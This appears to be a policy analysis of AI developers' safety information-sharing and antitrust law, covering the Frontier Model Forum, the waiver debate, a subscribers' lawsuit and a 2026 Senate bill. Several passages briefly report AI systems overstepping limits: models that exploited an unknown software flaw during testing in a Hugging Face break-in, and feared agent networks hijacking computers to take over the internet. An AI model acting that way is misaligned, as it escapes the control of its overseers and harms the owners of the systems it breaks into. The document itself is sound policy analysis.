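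Countering distillation could require the companies to act together, for instance by banning the same accounts or initially limiting new models to trusted customers. Competitors would then be agreeing on whom to serve, which antitrust law treats much more harshly than exchanging warnings.

Still, Bloomberg emphasizes active information sharing, while Meserole emphasizes a cautious conversation about identification. Members may have exchanged general patterns but not details of particular accounts, which would explain the difference. Or the three companies may have done more together than all six did, though Bloomberg's sources placed the sharing inside the Forum.

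Meserole is the better source on whether the Forum discussed countermeasures. He runs it and testified under oath, whereas Bloomberg relied on unnamed people. But he was careful to speak only for the Forum, so his testimony doesn't rule out talks elsewhere. He also wanted clearer law, which gave him some reason to emphasise the problem.

The episode suggests roughly how the Forum would handle the biological finding. Members could probably exchange the warning and the questions, but their lawyers would likely stop them before they discussed a common response, which is a reasonable place to stop under current law.

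Members' reports of distillation are weaker evidence that they would disclose their own failures. A company that reports distillation is complaining about someone else's misconduct, which it has a strong commercial interest in stopping, while reporting a dangerous result exposes a problem with its own product.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the Forum

The Forum saves a lot of time for a company that is willing to share its results. Its single agreement takes the place of the 15 that six companies would need to cover every pair. A researcher with an urgent finding doesn't have to wait for lawyers to negotiate confidentiality terms. She may also know whom to call, because the Forum has held meetings every two months for biosafety experts from inside and outside its member companies.

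The narrow scope also helps because members have less opportunity to discuss products, and recipients should get fewer irrelevant messages. Meserole argues that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He leads one of those channels, so he has an interest in the answer, but members spent a year on the first agreement, which suggests that he is right about speed.

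The lack of any duty to share is a serious problem because the results that rivals most need are often the most embarrassing or commercially damaging to disclose. A voluntary scheme will therefore tend to collect findings that are easier to disclose, such as jailbreaks, which every company expects to have. The Forum's published examples fit that pattern, though they are too few to prove it.

In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI knew by 6 July 2026 that its models had exploited an unknown software flaw during a test. The Forum's May brief had recommended voluntary sharing of near-misses and early warning signs of this kind. A message to the other members on 6 July could have led Anthropic to search its own records 17 days earlier than it did. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI sent one. Anthropic says the public disclosure prompted its search, so a private warning, if there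 was one, doesn't seem to have done so.

A duty to share would have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they expect sharing to bring regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Companies might also run fewer tests, or write less down, if they had to send every alarming result to their rivals. A narrow duty would be less likely to have this effect. For example, members could promise to send a warning, without details, within a week of concluding that a model had crossed a biological danger threshold.

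Such a promise is less likely because the members control the Forum. Its staff can encourage a company to disclose a result, but they work for a board on which that company sits. Nothing published suggests that they can inspect a member's evaluation records or penalise it for withholding results.

The Forum also leaves out companies whose models may have the same hazards. Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, nor any start-up or smaller company is a member. Even if all six members received the biological finding and fixed their models, someone could still get the same help from a non-member's model. Excluded companies might also complain that the Forum gives its members an unfair advantage.

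### Why do nuclear operators disclose more?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private safety body for the US nuclear industry, has much more power over its members than the Forum does. Utilities created it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Both INPO and the Forum depend on their members for money and keep most of what they learn confidential, but only INPO has hundreds of staff and inspects its members.

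About every two years, an INPO team that includes people from other utilities visits each plant to watch the staff work and look for problems. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and at a private meeting the industry's chief executives learn how the plants compare. Members also report equipment failures and operating mistakes. INPO circulates the lessons, and its inspectors check whether each plant has acted on them.

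A plant manager has little to gain by hiding a problem, because experienced visitors may find it anyway. A poor grade humiliates the chief executive and can cost money, since the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments when setting premiums. Federal rules also require operators to report serious events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so hiding one from INPO would achieve little.

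The companies also share an interest in preventing accidents, since another disaster at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

Even so, INPO has sometimes needed the regulator's help to get companies to act on its criticism. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the improvements it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988.

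Legal protection for confidential reports has also helped. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them to the public. Meserole asked Congress for similar clarity about when the public could obtain information that AI companies voluntarily give government agencies.

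AI developers would find it harder to be this open. Most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories, so they could warn a neighbour about a faulty valve without losing customers. The Forum's members compete for the same customers, and an inspector who studied a new model would learn trade secrets. US developers also don't need a federal operating licence of the kind a reactor needs, and they have no common insurer that could raise their premiums.

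The members could still copy parts of INPO by contract. Independent inspectors could check whether each member had reported the results it promised to, without showing those results to the other members. The Forum could then tell the six chief executives which companies had complied. This would put some pressure on a reluctant company, but the company could leave the Forum more easily than a nuclear operator could escape the NRC.

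### Will the Forum include other companies?

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it intended to try sharing information voluntarily with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It repeated the plan in a May brief. By early December it did not appear to have announced a start date or a participant, and its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists nothing newer than that brief. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a separate standards body, according to The Information.

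The Forum's main news since September is its proposal for a common severity rating for jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The proposed scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. It rates jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use.

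A company that received 200 jailbreaks from its rivals could use the ratings to decide which to fix first. The Forum could also send a rating to a non-member without sending the prompt. But the scale would not help much with the biological finding, which concerns what the model can do, not how someone got around its safeguards.

Admitting more companies would reduce the number of unprotected models, but each new participant could also leak a dangerous transcript. The Forum could limit this risk by sending non-members only warnings and test questions at first. SpaceXAI is an obvious candidate because it builds frontier models and its absence leaves the largest gap. But xAI accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets and is appealing the dismissal of its lawsuit, so the two companies may be reluctant to exchange private test results.

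## Is antitrust law really what holds the companies back?

Fear of antitrust law probably stops some useful exchanges between AI developers, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they share so few evaluation results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum spent a year with their lawyers on an agreement that expressly covers dangerous capabilities, and companies also withhold results they could lawfully publish on their own. Antitrust fear is a much better explanation of why developers have not agreed to slow down together. That idea caused a public argument and a lawsuit in September 2026.

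### What is the deterrence claim?

The claim is that companies forgo lawful exchanges because their lawyers can't rule out liability. This is true only if the exchange is probably legal, the company otherwise wants to make it, and the lawyers' doubts are what stop it. Most of the disagreement is about whether companies want to share.

Schnabel and Crane, writing in Just Security, make the fullest case that antitrust law holds the companies back. They call antitrust fears "a central factor" deterring developers from working together on the risks of their models, though they accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. They argue that the need for legal review can prevent an exchange even if no lawyer refuses it, because the analysis depends heavily on the facts and takes time. A busy researcher who would like to call her counterpart at another company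 may never ask for permission. Start-ups have even less time and money for legal review.

Some of their examples go well beyond sharing results. A recent executive order called for companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new models before release, though earlier reports had suggested 90. Several companies might be willing to allow more than 30 days, but each would worry about losing ground to rivals that launched sooner. They could all agree to wait longer, but that might count as an illegal restriction of output. Antitrust law is an obvious obstacle to such an agreement, but that is little evidence that it also stops a company from passing on a test score.

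### A lawyer's sum

A small legal risk can outweigh a modest benefit. Suppose the developer in the biological case is considering a regular exchange of warnings with its rivals, and expects to save $2 million by finding problems in its own models sooner. Its lawyer imagines a class action in which 10 million subscribers each claim to have lost one month's subscription, worth $20. Their losses would total $200 million, or $600 million after trebling. If the company has a 1% chance of facing such a suit and losing, the expected cost is $6 million, three times the benefit, so the lawyer advises against the exchange.

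The cost and the benefit are equal when the chance of losing is one in 300. If it is one in 1,000, the expected cost falls to $600,000 and the company should share. No court has ruled on such exchanges, so the lawyer has little basis for choosing between these figures. She may also be cautious for personal reasons, since her colleagues would blame her for a lawsuit but might never hear about an accident that a warning had prevented.

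The company's calculation also leaves out benefits to the public. If the exchange spared other people $50 million of expected harm, it would be well worth making, but none of that benefit would appear in the company's accounts. This uncounted benefit is the best argument for clarifying the law. Companies might share more if their lawyers could put the risk at one in 1,000 with some confidence, even if the rules stayed the same.

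The 1% estimate is probably much too high for a warning that covers only a biological hazard, because subscribers would struggle to prove any harm. It is more realistic for discussions that touch on launch dates. The claim that antitrust law deters companies from sharing results is therefore most convincing for exchanges that involve commercial plans or could lead to a joint delay.

### How good is the evidence?

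Much of the evidence comes from people who want the law to change. According to Just Security, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have for years called for government action in ways that suggest antitrust law is a barrier. By 2025, Anthropic had urged regulators to issue guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. That request came well before the 2026 debate over a slowdown, and guidance is less valuable to a would-be cartel than immunity. But asking for guidance takes a company almost no effort, and it gives the company a respectable explanation for not sharing.

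Outside experts have asked for clearer rules too. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, urged the agencies to give more certainty about several kinds of AI collaboration, including safety testing, so that ambiguity would not discourage useful work. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* supported antitrust investigations of the AI industry but called for the agencies to clarify their position on safety collaboration. These requests are good evidence that the law is unclear, but not that this has stopped a particular exchange.

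In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious in-house lawyers would be "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees" (quoted in Schnabel and Crane). But in March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, and researchers from rival companies published joint papers that year. The companies' lawyers allowed all of this even though there was no safe harbour and the agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024.

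That record isn't conclusive. The Forum had started work on its agreement before the guidelines disappeared, and the guidelines were generic. The exchanges were also formal projects that lawyers could review in advance, so the institute may still be right about an informal call between two researchers. Felstead suggests in Lawfare, a legal publication, that work on pre-release models may face more antitrust uncertainty than the 2025 exercise did.

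Schnabel and Crane also report that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for the lack of collaboration. This deserves some weight, because people speaking privately have less reason to repeat their company's lobbying position. But readers can't tell how many employees said it or which exchanges they had in mind. An employee may also know only that the legal department said no, and antitrust is an easier reason to give a colleague than not wanting to help competitors.

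In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies enforce that law, had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem, and believed that legitimate sharing of this kind was lawful. Their finding is therefore fairly strong evidence that legal advice can deter lawful exchanges. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a company that reports a cyber threat is usually describing an outsider's attack, while one that reports a dangerous evaluation result is describing its own product.

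The American developers share a commercial interest in stopping Chinese companies from copying their models through distillation, so rivalry alone can't explain a failure to cooperate against it. Chris Meserole's testimony that the Forum had not discussed how to counter distillation therefore suggests that antitrust advice does sometimes stop companies from doing what they want. But the members had discussed how to detect it, so their lawyers seem to have worried more about joint action than about exchanging information.

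Several of these witnesses stand to gain if people believe the claim. Developers would get legal protection, and Meserole runs an organisation they fund. Schnabel and Crane disclose that they developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also gave input on the bill that Senators Schiff and Banks introduced in July 2026. They may still be right, but even one documented case of lawyers blocking an exchange would be more persuasive than further testimony.

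### Would the companies share more if the law allowed it?

Developers have reasons to keep their findings private regardless of antitrust law. A competitor that receives a warning saves time and money on testing, and may avoid an embarrassing failure that would have driven its customers to the company that warned it. The developer that gives the warning may reveal trade secrets. It also has to admit that it has built something dangerous, and the news could reach customers, regulators or journalists. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public in September 2026 and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position has an extra reason to be careful about what it tells competitors.

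Outsiders find it hard to tell the two explanations apart, and adding a commercial cost to the lawyer's calculation shows why. In this table, the warning gives rivals an advantage that costs the developer $3 million.

| Invented case | Benefit to the developer | Expected damages | Advantage lost to rivals | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing a lawsuit | $2m | $6m | None | −$4m |
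| 0.1% chance of losing a lawsuit | $2m | $0.6m | None | +$1.4m |
| No legal risk, but rivals benefit | $2m | None | $3m | −$1m |
| 1% chance of losing, and rivals benefit | $2m | $6m | $3m | −$7m |

A developer withholds its results in three of these cases. An antitrust exemption would change its decision only when rivals don't benefit. If they do, sharing would still lose the developer $1 million, down from $7 million, so it would continue to withhold them. Its lawyers could honestly describe a serious legal risk even though removing that risk wouldn't change the company's decision.

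Companies withhold information even when antitrust law isn't in the way, which suggests that rivalry matters a great deal. Developers are free to publish their own results, yet their reports often leave out basic details of method, many of which would not help a terrorist. Within the Forum, the published examples of sharing are mostly jailbreaks and test materials, which are less embarrassing to disclose than a dangerous ability in a member's own model.

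Defenders of the deterrence claim can reasonably answer part of this. Publishing a result gives it to everyone, including customers and foreign competitors, so a company might refuse to publish something it would willingly tell five trusted rivals. Members may also have reported dangerous capabilities to one another in secret, but if so, antitrust law isn't preventing the exchange that matters most in the biological case.

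### The waiver debate of September 2026

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. His other main concern was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

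Amodei proposed three steps, which need not be taken strictly in order. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what others did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government could help without joining the talks, by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

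OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably in public on the same day. But Altman wrote, "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting to give the public confidence in the companies' safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, took the same position three days later.

OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with the deterrence claim, since OpenAI was one of the companies that had earlier suggested that antitrust law was a barrier. It may have meant only that common safety standards need no waiver, while a joint slowdown would. It also had a tactical reason for this position, because it was already talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Saying that such talks required an exemption would have come close to admitting that they were illegal.

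On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for AI regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Gold (2026) reported that week in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had been trying to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

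Andrew Ferguson, who enforces competition law as chairman of the FTC, was also sceptical. He doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are in some tension, because a company that wants binding rules from the government has less need to write rules with its competitors. But a company could sincerely want both if it expected legislation to take years.

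The administration called the request "moat-digging" (a moat is whatever keeps competitors out of a company's market). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which sounds much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver. These responses probably made the legal obstacle worse, because a lawyer who had hoped for a sympathetic regulator now had public statements suggesting that officials would view safety talks with suspicion.

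By November the debate had shifted somewhat. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) concentrated on legislative proposals and steps Anthropic could take alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether safety cooperation needed special protection or existing law was enough. Like most of the autumn's debate, that question was about competitors slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities rather than sharing their findings.

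### Is the waiver request a pretext?

Critics of the waiver argue that safety is a cover for collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. If they are right that such talks can already take place, the companies are asking for protection they don't need. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), argues that the companies' requests for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and the power to override state laws would all free them from the laws that apply to other businesses.

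The companies would have a lot to gain from a joint slowdown. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and companies rush to do it largely because their competitors will. If every leading company agreed to train new models less often, each could save money and sell its existing products for longer. The leader would also keep its lead, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Competitors in other industries have misused technical discussions to limit competition, as the German carmakers did when they agreed not to compete on cleaner exhaust.

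A self-interested proposal can still be sincere. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic also committed to admitting outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. A company interested only in collusion would have little reason to do this, though the commitment may help Anthropic's reputation.

The accusation is much weaker against a company that wants to share evaluation results. A cartel works only if its members withhold something customers want, such as a launch or a lower price. Companies that swap questions about failed laboratory procedures, and then make their own decisions, withhold almost nothing. Some of their findings could still help them coordinate, particularly regular reports on how quickly each company's next model was improving. Critics who oppose an antitrust waiver for a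 slowdown could still support clearer rules for sharing findings without contradicting themselves. Supporters of sharing gain little by tying their request to the much more controversial waiver.

Some antitrust lawyers also doubt that companies need a waiver. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In-house lawyers could presumably reach the same conclusion about a carefully limited exchange. Their reluctance may reflect how little their employers want the exchange, since lawyers usually work harder to find a legal route for a project the chief executive cares about.

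### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, gives the case name as *Buist v. Anthropic*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the plaintiffs come from Florida and California.

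They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow development, largely through the public exchange on 12 September, when the other three leaders endorsed Amodei's proposals. They also point to the employees' statement in July as a sign that coordination began earlier. According to Huamani, they argue that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and that companies harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would require.

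The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their complaint is about competitors taking the "shortcut" of agreeing among themselves. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that private agreements between profit-making companies would make AI more dangerous.

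The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. By early December, there appeared to be no public report of a ruling or of a formal reply from any defendant.

The plaintiffs have to prove both an agreement and harm to competition, and they face difficulties with each. Several chief executives praising the same essay may show only that they share an opinion. Amodei wrote in the essay that some coordination would need government support, which suggests that he did not think the companies had already reached an agreement. Harm to competition is hard to show because the plaintiffs sued within a week of the alleged agreement, before subscribers had much time to notice that their services were improving more slowly.

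The plaintiffs reportedly allege a restriction on output, not an exchange of evaluation results. Felstead argues in Lawfare that restricting output is what makes a joint pause so risky. A developer that warns a rival about a biological hazard, and leaves the rival to decide what to do, has not agreed to restrict output. The plaintiffs also accept decisions that companies make independently, which gives lawyers a fairly clear distinction to apply.

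The case may still make the companies more cautious. If it goes ahead, the plaintiffs will probably demand the companies' messages to one another about safety. If a developer warned a rival and both happened to postpone a launch, the plaintiffs could use the warning against them even if it was lawful, and the companies might spend years and millions of dollars explaining it. A lawyer who has just seen subscribers sue over an essay and some social media posts may well advise researchers not to write to competitors at all.

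### Has anyone enforced the law against safety sharing?

There appears to be no public case of a competition authority or private plaintiff taking legal action against AI companies for sharing safety findings.

The closest thing to a threat came in April 2026, shortly after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating against distillation. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the department did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". He added, "It's something we talk about every single day". Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that he declined to comment specifically on the work against distillation. That would worry a cautious lawyer, because Assefi neither objected to the cooperation nor said it was safe.

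The lack of enforcement is only modest evidence that sharing is legally safe, because companies have given authorities few exchanges to investigate. But OpenAI and Anthropic announced their 2025 exercise publicly, and the Forum publicised its agreement. If officials or private plaintiffs had wanted to challenge the sharing of safety findings, they could easily have found an example.

### What would separate the two explanations?

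Legal fear and commercial rivalry both produce silence, but they lead to different predictions about when companies will break it.

| What outsiders could observe | If fear of antitrust law is the main obstacle | If rivalry or embarrassment is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' behaviour after the government clarifies the rules | They soon exchange more, including findings about their own models | They continue to share mostly jailbreaks and outsiders' misconduct |
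| Safe details that a company could publish alone | It publishes most of them | It leaves many of them out |
| Private test methods, which carry little antitrust risk but may be commercially valuable | It shares them fairly readily | It keeps them |
| Requests that researchers make to their lawyers | Lawyers refuse many of them on antitrust grounds | Managers refuse them for commercial reasons, or never support them |

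On the second row, the evidence already favours rivalry as the explanation, because model reports leave out so much. The evidence on private test methods is mixed. The Forum's members say they have developed shared datasets, but outsiders can't see what each company held back. A change in the law would be the most informative test, particularly if it protected the exchange of findings without protecting a slowdown. Researchers would need to compare the kinds of findings companies shared before and after the change, since the total number could rise just because members sent one another more jailbreaks.

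Companies could provide better evidence now. Each could count the exchanges its researchers proposed in the past year and the number it turned down, and record whether the reason was antitrust law, trade secrets or commercial strategy. Interviews would also be necessary, because these records would miss exchanges that researchers never proposed, and Schnabel and Crane argue that slow legal review discourages researchers from asking at all. An independent body could combine the companies' figures and publish only the totals. The developers that want a waiver have the most to gain from such a count, if it supports what they have told the government.

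## What legal changes would make sharing safer, and what are the objections?

US companies can already ask antitrust officials about a planned exchange, but the answers often take months and don't bind private plaintiffs. A bill introduced in July 2026 would exempt many safety exchanges from antitrust law. It would protect the developer in the biological case fairly well, but it would also cover agreements to delay new models, which many antitrust experts think Congress should not exempt.

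### What can companies ask for already?

A company that plans to work with a competitor can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge the plan. The company has to ask before it starts, because the department doesn't review conduct that is already under way. A favourable letter describes only the department's current intentions, which can change. The department normally publishes both the request and its reply.

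The FTC issues advisory opinions for the same purpose. The commissioners answer new or important questions themselves and leave the rest to staff, whose views don't bind them. If the commissioners withdraw one of their own opinions, they won't act against a company that disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stops the conduct it covered.

Just Security points out that both procedures often take months, far too long for a researcher who has just found a biological hazard. But the Frontier Model Forum would only have to ask once. Its request could describe who receives findings, what they may do with them and which subjects are off limits. A favourable letter would then cover every later warning that followed those rules. The department did something similar in 2000, when it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it had no plans to challenge an exchange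 of cybersecurity information among energy companies.

The two agencies could also promise faster answers to AI safety requests without any new law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they committed to answering public-health requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

Subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue a company that had a favourable letter. The letter might help its defence, but a judge would not have to agree with it.

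The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits what private plaintiffs can win. To get the full benefit, partners in a research venture must notify both agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement, and the government then publishes a notice naming them. In the lawyer's calculation from the previous section, limiting plaintiffs to actual damages would cut the possible loss from $600 million to $200 million. A 1% chance of losing would then have an expected cost of $2 million, equal to the developer's expected gain from the exchange.

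According to Just Security, the Act will rarely help because formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving safety work. That is true of a phone call between two researchers, but it is less convincing for the Forum, because its members signed a contract in March 2025 and the Act expressly covers exchanging research information. If the members didn't file a notice by late June 2025, they would probably need a new or amended agreement to qualify. Even if they qualified, the Act would not cover a joint delay.

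In 2004, Congress extended similar protection to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. The safety standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might therefore be protected while the three companies are not.

### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

For 24 years, companies could also consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the two agencies published in 2000. The guidelines explained which agreements the agencies treated as illegal in themselves and how they weighed the rest. They also included two safety zones. The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration if the participants together held no more than 20% of each market it affected, or if at least three other independent groups could do comparable research.

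These zones would have done little for the Forum. Its six members almost certainly hold far more than 20% of the market for frontier models. The research zone might have covered a project between OpenAI and Anthropic, since Google, Meta and others could have done similar work. If all six members had taken part, they would have needed three comparable rivals outside the group.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. The FTC's commissioners voted three to two for withdrawal, with Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, voting against. Just Security argues that the withdrawal made companies more uncertain about working together on AI risks. It probably did, but the guidelines never mentioned AI, and the Forum's lawyers would have had to do much the same analysis with them in place.

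In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace them. According to Just Security, those requesting guidance on AI security included RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Mercatus Center, the Law Reform Institute and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute. Security researchers and free-market economists don't often want the same thing from antitrust officials, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the current position is unclear.

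Views differ on whether guidance would be enough. Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute, who co-wrote the Just Security article, considers guidance a useful first step towards legislation, and Rinehart has also endorsed the July bill. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November would stop at guidance.

The Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, but the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its article that summer. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November, and the agencies do not appear to have replaced the 2000 guidelines since.

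### What happened with cybersecurity?

Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. In April 2014 the two agencies issued a joint statement to reassure companies nervous about sharing information on cyber threats. They wrote that antitrust law was not and should not be "a roadblock" to legitimate sharing, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning would cover questions about failed laboratory procedures, but it applies less well to the scores of an unreleased model.

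The statement described only how federal officials would use their powers. Private plaintiffs and states could still sue, and Just Security reports that enough uncertainty remained that Congress acted. The 2015 cyber-sharing law, signed 20 months after the statement, exempted companies from antitrust liability when they exchange certain information about cyber threats or help one another deal with them. Just Security accepts that the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but the main benefit was that lawyers could point to a statute.

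The 2015 law probably covers a few AI findings already. When OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw during testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could probably have described the flaw to its rivals under the law's exemption. But the law deals with threats to computer systems, so it wouldn't cover a finding that a model can help with a biological weapon.

Companies also can't be sure that the law will stay in force. Congress gave it a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for several days. The next renewal lasted until the end of September 2026. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the House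 approved another extension, to 11 December, which President Trump was expected to sign. If he did, the law is in force in early December 2026 but is due to expire within days.

Most officials and businesses support a long renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has persistently opposed renewing the law without changes, according to Defense One. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the short extensions make it hard for companies to plan. An AI developer would have the same problem if it spent a year building an exchange that relied on an exemption and the exemption then lapsed.

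The lapses could have provided evidence on whether legal protection affects how much companies share. Defense One reports that industry groups warned sharing would fall without the law, but it does not report any measured decline.

### What would the 2026 bill protect?

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. Six Republicans and three Democrats introduced a House bill with the same title (H.R. 9914) that day, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. Neither bill appears to have had a vote.

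The Senate bill protects work on six kinds of risk. In each case it is enough that an AI system has the potential to cause the problem, including during training and testing, so the bill covers pre-release models. The system might:

- be stolen, distilled, weaponised or developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
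- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health;
- substantially reduce the ability of its developer, users, evaluators or the government to monitor, control or shut it down;
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- be open to unauthorised access that could lead to one of these results or would benefit one of the four countries.

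Under the bill, companies could exchange information or assistance about these risks without telling the government. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so a company could lend a rival its testing tools or a biologist. Companies could also swap tests before anyone had found a hazard, because the bill covers identifying and evaluating risks as well as reducing them. All five steps of the ladder, from a bare warning to access to the model, could qualify.

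**Agreeing to delay.** The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. The companies would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

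Limits on use could include banning the same customers, so several developers could agree to close accounts they suspected of distillation for a Chinese company, provided they notified the department first. The Forum's members had not discussed such an agreement by June.

**Exclusive purpose.** Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an "insubstantial" part of the action can serve other purposes. If the developer sent a rival its scores in biology, cybersecurity and ordinary programming, the biology score would clearly serve a security purpose, but the programming score probably wouldn't. The bill doesn't specify how much irrelevant material is too much, so a careful lawyer would remove the programming score.

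This condition could cause more trouble for a joint delay, because a developer that postpones a training run may save hundreds of millions of dollars. The definition depends on the delay's purpose, not its effects, so an incidental saving might not matter. But plaintiffs would look for emails in which finance staff welcomed the saving, as evidence of purpose.

**Internal controls.** A recipient would lose its protection if it used the information for anything other than a covered security purpose or lacked reasonable controls to limit other uses. Keeping its safety researchers apart from its product teams would probably satisfy the controls requirement. The bill does not make the sender's protection depend on the recipient's controls.

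**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company has to raise it in court and show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. A plaintiff could still sue, demand documents and cause the company considerable expense.

The bill could still change the lawyer's advice in the earlier example. If it cuts the chance of losing $600 million from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $0.6 million. A 2% chance of a lawsuit that costs $20 million to defend adds $0.4 million. The total expected cost is then $1 million, half the company's expected gain from the exchange, so the lawyer could recommend it.

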